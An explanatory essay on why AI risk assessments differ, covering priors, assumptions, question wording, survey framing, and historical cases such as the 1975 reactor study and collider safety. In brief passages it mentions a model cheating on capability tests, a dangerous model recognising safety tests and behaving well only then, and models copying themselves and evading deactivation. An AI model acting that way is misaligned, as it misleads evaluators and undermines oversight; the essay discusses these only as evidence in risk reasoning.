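# Stating assumptions and locating disagreement in AI risk assessments

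## How two risk assessments of the same technology can differ

A risk assessment describes the harm a technology could do, how probable that harm is and how bad it would be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a well-known one for nuclear reactors in 1975. More recently, researchers and forecasters have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence (AI), and their results differ widely.

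In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. It recruited eleven sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts), and eleven specialists who were concerned about it. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) reports that, by the end, the median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%, about 170 times as much. The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which yearly world output stays below $1 trillion, or the population below one million, for at least a million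 years.

An earlier tournament by the same institute produced a smaller gap on a narrower question. AI specialists put the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that someone would develop "powerful AI" by then, so doubt about whether the technology will arrive can explain little of that gap.

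### The parts of a risk assessment

An assessment has five parts: a question, a model, inputs, a result and a use. The question names the event and the period. The model is the analyst's account of how the event could happen, which may be a detailed chain of failures or only a comparison with past cases. The inputs are the data and judgments the analyst puts into the model. The result may be a single probability, a range, a curve or an adjective such as "low". The use is the decision somebody has to make with the result.

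Much of this vocabulary goes back to nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) divided the analyst's task into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each row of a table lists a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole table. They rejected the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but few people would call them the same risk.

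Kaplan and Garrick also added a row to their table of scenarios for those nobody had thought of. They were responding to critics of the 1975 reactor study who said that no list of scenarios could be complete. They proposed estimating the likelihood of such scenarios from the number of years reactors had operated without one. A new technology has few years of operation, so the analyst has to rely more on judgment.

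For Kaplan and Garrick, the purpose of assessing risk is always to inform a decision. People who refuse to put numbers on a risk do not avoid relying on forecasts. The economist Ezra Karger, who worked on both of the institute's studies, points out in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers already rely implicitly on their own forecasts and other people's.

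### What a probability means for an event that can happen only once

The concerned group's "20%", like other forecasts of AI catastrophe, expresses a person's degree of confidence. It cannot be a frequency like those an insurer takes from accident records, because nobody can run the century a thousand times and count the catastrophes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes degree of confidence from two other main concepts of probability: a physical property of things in the world, such as a radium atom's tendency to decay, and the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* argues that every published "p(doom)", the informal name for a forecast of AI catastrophe, is a degree of confidence, and adds that television viewers understandably mistake the figure for an estimate of how likely the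 event really is.

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. One way to define it is by a fair price. Someone with a credence of 30% in rain tomorrow would consider 30 pence a fair price to buy or sell a ticket that pays one pound if it rains. Kaplan and Garrick instead use a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000, from which you draw one blindfolded. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence you would have of drawing number 632 or lower, and you can use the same figure for a horse race that will take place only once.

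A prior is the credence a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. A commuter who knows that one train in ten runs late has a prior of 10% that her train will be late, before she looks at the departure board.

A conditional probability is the probability that one thing is true given that another is true. A fair die lands on 1 with probability 1/6. Given that it has landed on an odd number, the probability of a 1 is 1/3. In general, the probability of A given B is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of B. For the die, this is 1/6 divided by 1/2.

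Odds are the ratio of the chance that a claim is true to the chance that it is false. The commuter's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, the concerned group's 20% is 1 to 4, and the sceptics' 0.12% is roughly 1 to 830. Odds are convenient because, by Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies them by a fixed factor.

Uncertainty can come from chance in the world (aleatory) or from lack of knowledge (epistemic). Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates both with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. How the die will fall is aleatory uncertainty, and what is on the three hidden faces is epistemic. You might put the probability of a star on the next roll at 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. You know of only one star among six faces, so the evidence makes you certain of a star only to the degree 1/6. The three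 hidden faces could also have stars, so a star is plausible to the degree 4/6. All three are reasonable answers to different questions. Lohn argues that ignorance far outweighs randomness in AI risk, where there is no history of repeated events to draw on.

### Six places where two assessments part

Suppose an electricity company plans to hand control of a regional grid to an AI system and asks two analysts, Ruth and Colin, how likely the system is to cause a major blackout. Ruth reports 1% and Colin reports 10%. They may have answered different questions, made different assumptions, started from different priors, interpreted the evidence differently, represented uncertainty differently or used different decision rules. Any one of these differences is enough to produce the whole gap.

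Two assessments can differ because they answer different questions. Ruth estimated the chance of a blackout in the system's first year, and Colin estimated the chance over ten years. Both believe that the chance is 1% in each year, independently of the others. Over ten years that comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, which Colin rounds up to 10%. They disagree only about which period the company meant. The wording of the question also made a large difference in the 2023 study. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, which included a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. The institute changed the period and the outcome together, so the figures do not show how much each change contributed. The wording also does not explain the original gap, since both groups had answered the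 same question about 2100.

Suppose both analysts now take up the ten-year question. They agree that there is a 10% chance of a serious fault. Ruth assumes that engineers will be able to take back manual control in time in nine cases out of ten, so her estimate is 1%. Colin assumes that after a few years without practice they will never manage it, so his estimate stays at 10%. If neither of them writes this down, the company will conclude that they disagree about the software, when they actually disagree about whether the engineers could take over in time. Similar assumptions matter in the AI debate. 80,000 Hours lists views on humanity's ability to coordinate and to regulate AI development among the differences between the tournament's two groups.

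The analysts may also share their assumptions but have different priors. Ruth bases her prior on the record of ordinary control software and estimates the probability of a blackout at about 2%, or odds of 2 to 99. Colin bases his on the record of first-of-a-kind systems and estimates it at about 18%, or 2 to 9. The company then runs a trial in which nothing goes wrong. Both think this result is half as likely for a system that will later cause a blackout as for one that won't, so each halves the odds. Ruth's become 1 to 99, or 1%, and Colin's become 1 to 9, or 10%. Colin's odds are still 11 times Ruth's, as they were before the trial.

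Whether two rational people with the same evidence can assess a risk differently is disputed. Kaplan and Garrick hold that they cannot. In their example, a man in Los Angeles would have said that reaching into his mailbox was safe, while anyone who knew that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it would have said the opposite. Risk is relative to the observer in this sense, but one sentence of warning would remove the difference. Orthodox Bayesians in the tradition of the statistician Bruno de Finetti disagree with Kaplan and Garrick. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require only that a person's credences obey the rules of probability and change in the right way with new evidence, so people can start from almost any credences. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the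 institute's earlier tournament moved neither side materially. That result fits de Finetti's view better, but it does not refute Kaplan and Garrick, because nobody can share a lifetime of background knowledge in four months.

Suppose instead that both analysts start at 10% and read the trial differently. Ruth thinks a sound system is eleven times as likely as a dangerous one to produce a clean trial, so her odds of a blackout fall from 1:9 to 1:99, or about 1%. Colin points out that the trial took place in a mild winter, when any system would have passed, so his estimate stays at 10%. They disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the claim that the system will cause a blackout, Ruth's ratio is 1/11 and Colin's is 1. In the 2023 study, the concerned participants were more willing to give weight to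 theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help in forecasting. The same argument could therefore change one group's estimates considerably and the other's very little.

The analysts can agree on all of this and still report different numbers, because they represent their uncertainty differently. For example, both might assign a weight of 1% to the evidence for a blackout and 90% to the evidence against it, and regard the remaining 9% as unknown. In Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical alternative to ordinary probability, the weight of evidence for a claim is its Belief, and the weight not counted against it is its Plausibility. Ruth reports the Belief, which is 1%, while Colin reports the Plausibility, which is 10%.

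Lohn applies this to the 2023 study, in which the sceptics started at 0.1% and the concerned at 25%. Both groups could have had a Belief in catastrophe of 0.05% and still given probabilities 250 times apart, if the sceptics had a great deal of evidence against catastrophe and the concerned had almost none and treated nearly everything as unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, since the institute did not ask participants for their Belief. Lohn infers from the reasons they gave that their Beliefs did differ. Kaplan and Garrick would see no need for a second vocabulary, because they regard probability as the proper tool when data are scarce.

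The remaining difference is the decision rule, which turns beliefs and stakes into a choice. Ruth and Colin now agree that the probability of a blackout could be as high as 10% and that their best estimate is 1%. Ruth advises the company to choose the option with the best average result, so she uses the best estimate. Colin advises it to guard against the worst case the evidence allows, so his summary gives 10%. They could just as easily have both reported 1% and still given opposite advice.

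Two assessments can also give very different estimates but similar advice. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 study regarded their own low forecasts as worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die.

Real disputes usually combine several of these differences, and researchers have begun to ask which matter most in arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examined what prominent optimists and pessimists had said on the Lex Fridman podcast and sorted their disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. The disagreements were mainly causal and predictive, and only to a small extent moral. In Ruth and Colin's terms, most of the dispute is about the assumptions and the reading of the evidence. However, this method could miss large differences in priors, because speakers on a podcast give their arguments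 but seldom mention the credence they started from.

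## What counts as an assumption, and why to state it

An assumption is a claim that an analyst relies on without showing that it is true. In the blackout example, Ruth assumed that engineers would take back manual control in nine cases out of ten, which is a parameter value in her model. Her other assumptions included a definition of a major blackout, which set how many homes must lose power and for how long, and a scope of one grid and one period. She may also have assumed a condition, that the regulator would issue no new rules in that period. She chose a structure for her model in which a blackout could happen only through a software fault followed by a failed takeover. If it never occurred to her that someone might hack the system, she unintentionally gave that route a probability of zero, which is an omission.

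Ruth should write down each of these assumptions because her result depends on them. Other competent analysts would choose differently, so a reader can't infer her choices from her reputation alone. A reader who thinks her figure of nine in ten is too optimistic can substitute another number and recalculate, but only if Ruth has printed the figure rather than just saying that she made "reasonable assumptions".

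### Definitions

Writers on AI risk often leave the outcome undefined. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found both critics and proponents using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio appears to treat all three as synonyms in a 2023 article. In her book *Unmasking AI*, Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on existential risk, moves between weapons, the deaths of individuals and structural violence without clearly separating them.

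Swoboda and colleagues propose that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term more broadly, to include a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia from which humanity cannot recover. The narrower meaning is easier to apply, but someone who thinks a permanent worldwide dictatorship is much more likely than extinction would have to report a low existential risk, however worried she was.

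Other definitions are far looser. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study that two research groups at MIT published in June 2026. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded that $100 billion threshold. You could accept all 18 judgments and still agree with the sceptics in the 2023 study, who put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%.

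### How wording moves the answers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and often gives different versions of a question to random subsets of them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some of them estimated when machines, without human help, could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the same for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But respondents gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this point by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

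AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, based on answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the dates had moved to 2042 and 2098.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
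| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for tasks moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, a year that included the launch of ChatGPT. Many people took that as a dramatic change of opinion. In the same survey, asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" made five times as much difference to the date.

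Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap, and the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of that job may have made their predictions later.

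The survey also compared two formats of the same question. Half the respondents named the years in which the chance of an event would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that the event would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the same event, under the same definition, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Neither format is obviously right, so anyone summarizing the results honestly has to give both dates or say how they combined them.

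Answers to the questions about catastrophe vary less, but still noticeably. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In the later survey, the median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Portfolio points out that the survey worded this question to cover extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so quoting the 10% as a chance of extinction is a mistake.

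Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers answered an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one. The two results are compatible, because a person can give a disaster a 10% chance and worry more about something already happening. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys.

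People who summarise survey answers also make assumptions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a median year, and suggests telling readers that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better, but this one covers "all tasks or occupations" together, so a reader would attribute its whole width to uncertainty about AI, when some of it comes from the wording of the questions.

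### Scope and condition

In 2026 several AI researchers gave personal estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects three of them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

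These figures don't show which of the three is most alarmed. A 10% risk in every decade gives a cumulative risk of 50% after about 66 years, so Hubinger and Irving might agree completely. Williams's overall estimate could even be the lowest. If he thought there was only a 10% chance that nobody would regulate or slow down, and no danger otherwise, it would be 7%. He may not think this, but a newspaper that prints "70%" without the condition has attributed to him a view he did not state.

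The effect of a condition is hard to measure when other things change with it. The organisers of a public event at Harvard took the 2023 survey's question about extinction or disempowerment and added a remark in brackets about "unimpeded" AI development. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers. The added condition may explain part of this difference, but so may the self-selected audience, the multiple-choice format and two more years of progress in AI. The MIT experts provide a cleaner comparison because they judged the same risks with and without cost-effective countermeasures. With countermeasures, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to 5.

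### The structure of a model: the 1975 reactor study

WASH-1400, a 1975 reactor study, traced the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core and gave each failure a probability. It put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

The result depended heavily on how the study combined failures. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in every thousand times the operators need them. If the pumps fail independently, both will fail together once in a million times. If whatever stops one always stops the other, such as a fire in a shared cable room, both will fail together once in a thousand. When the true rate lay between such extremes, the study sometimes used their geometric mean, which for these pumps is about 1 in 32,000. This is a convention, not a measurement,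 and a reader who sees only the 1 in 32,000 cannot know that the defensible answers differ by a factor of a thousand.

In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported on the study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated its error bounds. It blamed inadequate data, the difficulty of putting numbers on failures with a common cause, and some questionable statistics. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

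Lewis and his colleagues could find these faults because the report described its methods. They also complained that the report was very hard to follow, which is a real objection to stating every assumption. If a study lists hundreds of assumptions, readers may be unable to find the few that matter. The remedy is to put those few first and leave the rest to an appendix. An analyst can identify the important ones by changing each input in turn and seeing how much the result changes.

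### The values of the inputs: laboratory-made flu

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public-health researcher Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk from experiments that make dangerous flu viruses more transmissible. They took a 0.2% chance per laboratory per year that a worker would become infected, based on American records of high-containment laboratories. They put the chance that such an infection would spread widely at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% that one laboratory will start a pandemic in one year. They thought the pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability of 0.1%, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

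Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam whose laboratory had done such experiments, replied in 2015. He argued that records from ordinary high-containment laboratories did not describe his own. He lowered the infection rate to account for its extra containment and trained, vaccinated staff, and lowered the risk of spread because the laboratory could isolate and treat anyone exposed. He calculated that his laboratory would cause a pandemic once in billions of years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply one in every 1,000 to 10,000 years of work, so the two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000.

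The estimates differ so much because Fouchier multiplied several reductions together. Three safeguards that each cut the risk to a tenth will together cut it to a thousandth, but only if they fail independently. A careless worker might skip the vaccination, tear a glove and fail to report it, all in the same week. Lipsitch and Inglesby instead applied an average infection rate to a laboratory that may have been much safer than average. I would trust their rate more than his because it comes from actual accidents, while few laboratories have used his safeguards long enough to show how much they help.

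Both sides also had reasons to prefer the inputs they chose. Fouchier wanted to continue the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby were calling for a moratorium. An analyst can state every input truthfully and still have chosen them to suit the conclusion. Stating the inputs does not prevent this, but it lets an opponent point to the one the conclusion depends on.

### Omissions and scoring rules: measuring what AI can do

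Few published estimates of AI risk are as complete as those for flu. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), most attempts measure only what a model can do. They often leave out how an attacker would behave, whom he would target and how the harm would occur. Published work that quantifies risk also tends to neglect dependencies between events, the same weakness the Lewis group found in the reactor study. Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as one input to a risk model, which should produce a probability and an amount of harm.

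That input can depend heavily on an assumption. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

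How to score cheating is a matter of definition, and the right choice depends on how the result will be used. A company that wants finished work should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about the most the model could do may not want to, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. If METR had published only the lowest figure, with a note on how it scored cheating, it would have disclosed the assumption, but readers could not have known that another rule would raise the result more than twentyfold. Having to publish the results under the alternative rules as well makes selective disclosure much harder.

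### When the whole argument may be wrong

No list of assumptions is complete, since nobody can list a mistake they haven't noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, suggest allowing for such mistakes by estimating how likely the argument as a whole is to be unsound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X given A. The probability of X itself is

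P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. You think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.000001,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. The authors could improve their calculation until it gave zero, and your estimate would still be one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. For a decision about the collider, that number is no more useful than one in a billion unless the argument behind it is almost infallible.

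A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. Physics may be more reliable than biomedicine, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody in his day knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

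Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders, which critics feared might turn the Earth into "strange matter" or create a black hole that would consume it. One analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the strange matter risk from a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported.

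The safety case did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, however dangerous the collisions were. When they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The episode supports the argument's claim that experts overlook serious flaws, but correcting this one gave no reason to think the danger was greater.

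Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from a flawed safety argument would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider to be acceptable. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a value that low without a substantive argument.

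That value, P(X|not A), is the weak point of the method, because hardly anyone knows how to estimate it. Changing it from one in a thousand to one in a million in the first example lowers the corrected risk to two in a billion. In *Unknown unknowns* (2016), the philosopher Robert Crease objects to this style of reasoning more generally, arguing that people who invoke unknown unknowns to get colliders closed do science a disservice. Ord and colleagues anticipate the worry that their argument would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that nobody has a plausible mechanism by which a dropped pencil destroys the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. Physicists had at least discussed such mechanisms for colliders, but a mechanism can be conceivable and still have a probability far below 0.15%.

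Doubt about an argument does not always raise the risk. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob's lottery ticket. The lottery may be rigged, which would make the usual calculation of his chances wrong. But there is no more reason to think it is rigged in his favour than in anyone else's, so his chance of winning stays the same. The formula gives the same result, because P(X|not A) equals P(X|A). Ord and colleagues accept the general point but answer that when a report's figure is extremely low, almost any other value would be higher.

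Their remedy is to add independent arguments. A 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three: that any black holes would quickly decay, that any that didn't decay could not shed their electric charge, and that if they could, such black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. As with the pumps, that figure is too low if one mistake in the physics could undermine more than one argument.

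The correction makes less difference to the much higher figures in the AI debate, unless the chance of a flaw is also much higher. It may well be, since arguments about future AI are less secure than arguments in physics. Suppose a sceptic's argument gives 0.12% and a concerned person's gives 20%. Each allows a 50% chance that their own argument is unsound, and would estimate 1% if it is. The sceptic's estimate then rises to 0.56% and the concerned person's falls to 10.5%, which shrinks the ratio between them from about 170 to 19. The participants in the 2023 study may already have made this kind of allowance, because they gave their overall credences rather than the output of a model. The two would also have to agree on the 1%, which has to come from their priors because neither can take it from the argument they now doubt.

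## Disagreement that comes from different priors

After the clean trial Ruth and Colin both halved their odds of a blackout, so Colin's odds stayed 11 times Ruth's. The same arithmetic applies to the 2023 study, where the sceptics started at a median of 0.1% and the concerned participants at 25%. Two people with those priors could accept the same new evidence, interpret it in the same way, and end up much further apart in percentage points.

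### Bayes' rule in odds form

A posterior is the credence a person holds after taking a piece of evidence into account. Bayes' rule gives it in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The sceptic's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, and the concerned person's 25% is odds of 1 to 3. Suppose both learn something that is ten times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as it is if AI won't. Then

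sceptic: 1/999 × 10 = 10/999, which is a probability of 10/1,009, or about 1%;

concerned: 1/3 × 10 = 10/3, which is a probability of 10/13, or about 77%.

The concerned person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, as they were before the evidence, because both multiplied their odds by the same number. But the gap between their probabilities has grown from 25 percentage points to 76, while the ratio of their probabilities has fallen from 250 to 78. You could cite the gap to claim that the two had moved apart, or the ratio to claim that they had moved closer together.

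More evidence does eventually bring them together. Each row of this table adds another independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 1 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 99.97% | 9.1 |

The combined likelihood ratio has to be about 9,000 for both people to reach 90%, although the concerned person needs a ratio of only 27. The pieces of evidence also have to be independent, since two reports of the same experiment count only once.

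According to 80,000 Hours, the sceptics in the 2023 study said they would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to about 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That implies a likelihood ratio of roughly 10, which is already strong evidence. The sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of such a finding by 2030.

Evidence can't move a prior of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. The hacking route that Ruth left out of her model would therefore stay at zero whatever evidence she added.

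### Where priors come from

Most priors come from a reference class, the set of past cases an analyst uses to get a base rate for a new one. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which fairly quickly led to the extinction of several other species. Both patterns are real, and AI belongs to both classes because it is another technology and may also be the first thing more capable than people.

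When there are few past cases or none, an analyst can try to build a prior from ignorance. The best-known method is the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it will happen on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no trials at all, the rule gives 1/2.

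Humans have existed for about 300,000 years without going extinct. If we treat each year as a trial, the chance of extinction next year is about 1 in 300,000, and the chance by 2100 is about 0.025%. This is about a fifteenth of the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI alone. But for nearly all of those years, no technology could have killed everyone, so someone who thinks AI is new in that respect will not accept them as a reference class. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection to the cosmic-ray argument also applies here, since nobody could have observed a record that ended in extinction.

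Laplace's rule gives a very different impression when applied to whether researchers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. If the field began with the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, seventy years have passed without success, and the rule gives a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next year and a 51% chance by 2100. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, objected in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) that the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. Counting each day as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised that first-year chance to 99.7%.

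Davidson's remedy was to base the first-year chance of success on other ambitious research goals, such as developing technologies that transformed society and proving famous mathematical conjectures. He chose about 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. If that chance is p, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(1/p + n). After 70 years of failure, his central estimate gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, the high one 30% and the low one 6%. He then considered other ways of counting trials, such as by growth in computing power, and arrived at about 8% by 2036, with a range of 1% to 18%.

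These priors are only "semi-informative" because Davidson deliberately left out how promising current AI systems are. They also depend on the choice of reference class, which requires a judgment about which research goals resemble AGI. They concern only whether AGI will arrive, and the two groups in the 2023 study barely disagreed about that. There are no trials to count when estimating the chance that AGI would be catastrophic once it existed.

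A prior can also take the form of a burden of proof. Ezra Karger told 80,000 Hours that in exchanges during the institute's earlier tournament, an expert cited Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. A superforecaster who expects the other side to prove its case has a low prior for catastrophe. A concerned person may reply that whoever builds a machine more capable than people should have to prove it is safe, which amounts to a high prior. The two can then rebut each other's arguments for months without either changing their default. It would help if both gave their defaults as numbers and stated the likelihood ratio they would need to change their minds.

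A burden of proof is sometimes a decision rule. A court acquits a defendant who is 60% likely to be guilty because it considers a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. The judge can do this without believing the defendant is innocent.

### When people also disagree about the likelihoods

So far both people have used the same likelihood ratio. If their ratios differ, the same evidence can move their credences in opposite directions. Suppose a company announces that its new model made no mistakes in a long series of safety tests. The sceptic thinks a safe model is twice as likely as a dangerous one to produce this result, so her ratio is 1/2. The concerned person thinks a capable and dangerous model would recognise the tests and behave perfectly, while a harmless one would make a few mistakes, and his ratio is 2. The sceptic's credence falls from 0.1% to 0.05% and the concerned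 person's rises from 25% to 40%, so his odds are now more than 1,300 times hers.

Both applied Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree about whether models can recognise a test, and the announcement could not settle that. But researchers could study that question directly, so this kind of disagreement is easier to work on than a difference in priors.

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Both groups said afterwards that they held their original view more strongly. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp argued in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (2014) that people with different background beliefs, for example about which researchers to trust, can move apart in this way while following Bayes' rule correctly. On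 their account, the experiment doesn't necessarily prove bias, although people often cite it as proof.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly hold different credences. Suppose Ruth and Colin both start with even odds of a blackout. Ruth reads a maintenance log with a likelihood ratio of 4 and arrives at 80%. Colin reads an independent inspection report with a ratio of 1/2 and arrives at 33%. They tell each other only these percentages. Because each knows the other started at even odds, Ruth can work out that Colin's evidence had a ratio of 1/2, and Colin can work out that Ruth's had a ratio of 4. Both then calculate odds of 4 × 1/2, or 2 to 1, and agree on 67%.

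The theorem has four premises. The two people must have the same prior. Each must update it by Bayes' rule on everything they learn. Each must know what kinds of evidence the other might have seen, but need not know what the other actually saw. And their current credences must be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. If all four premises hold, their credences are equal.

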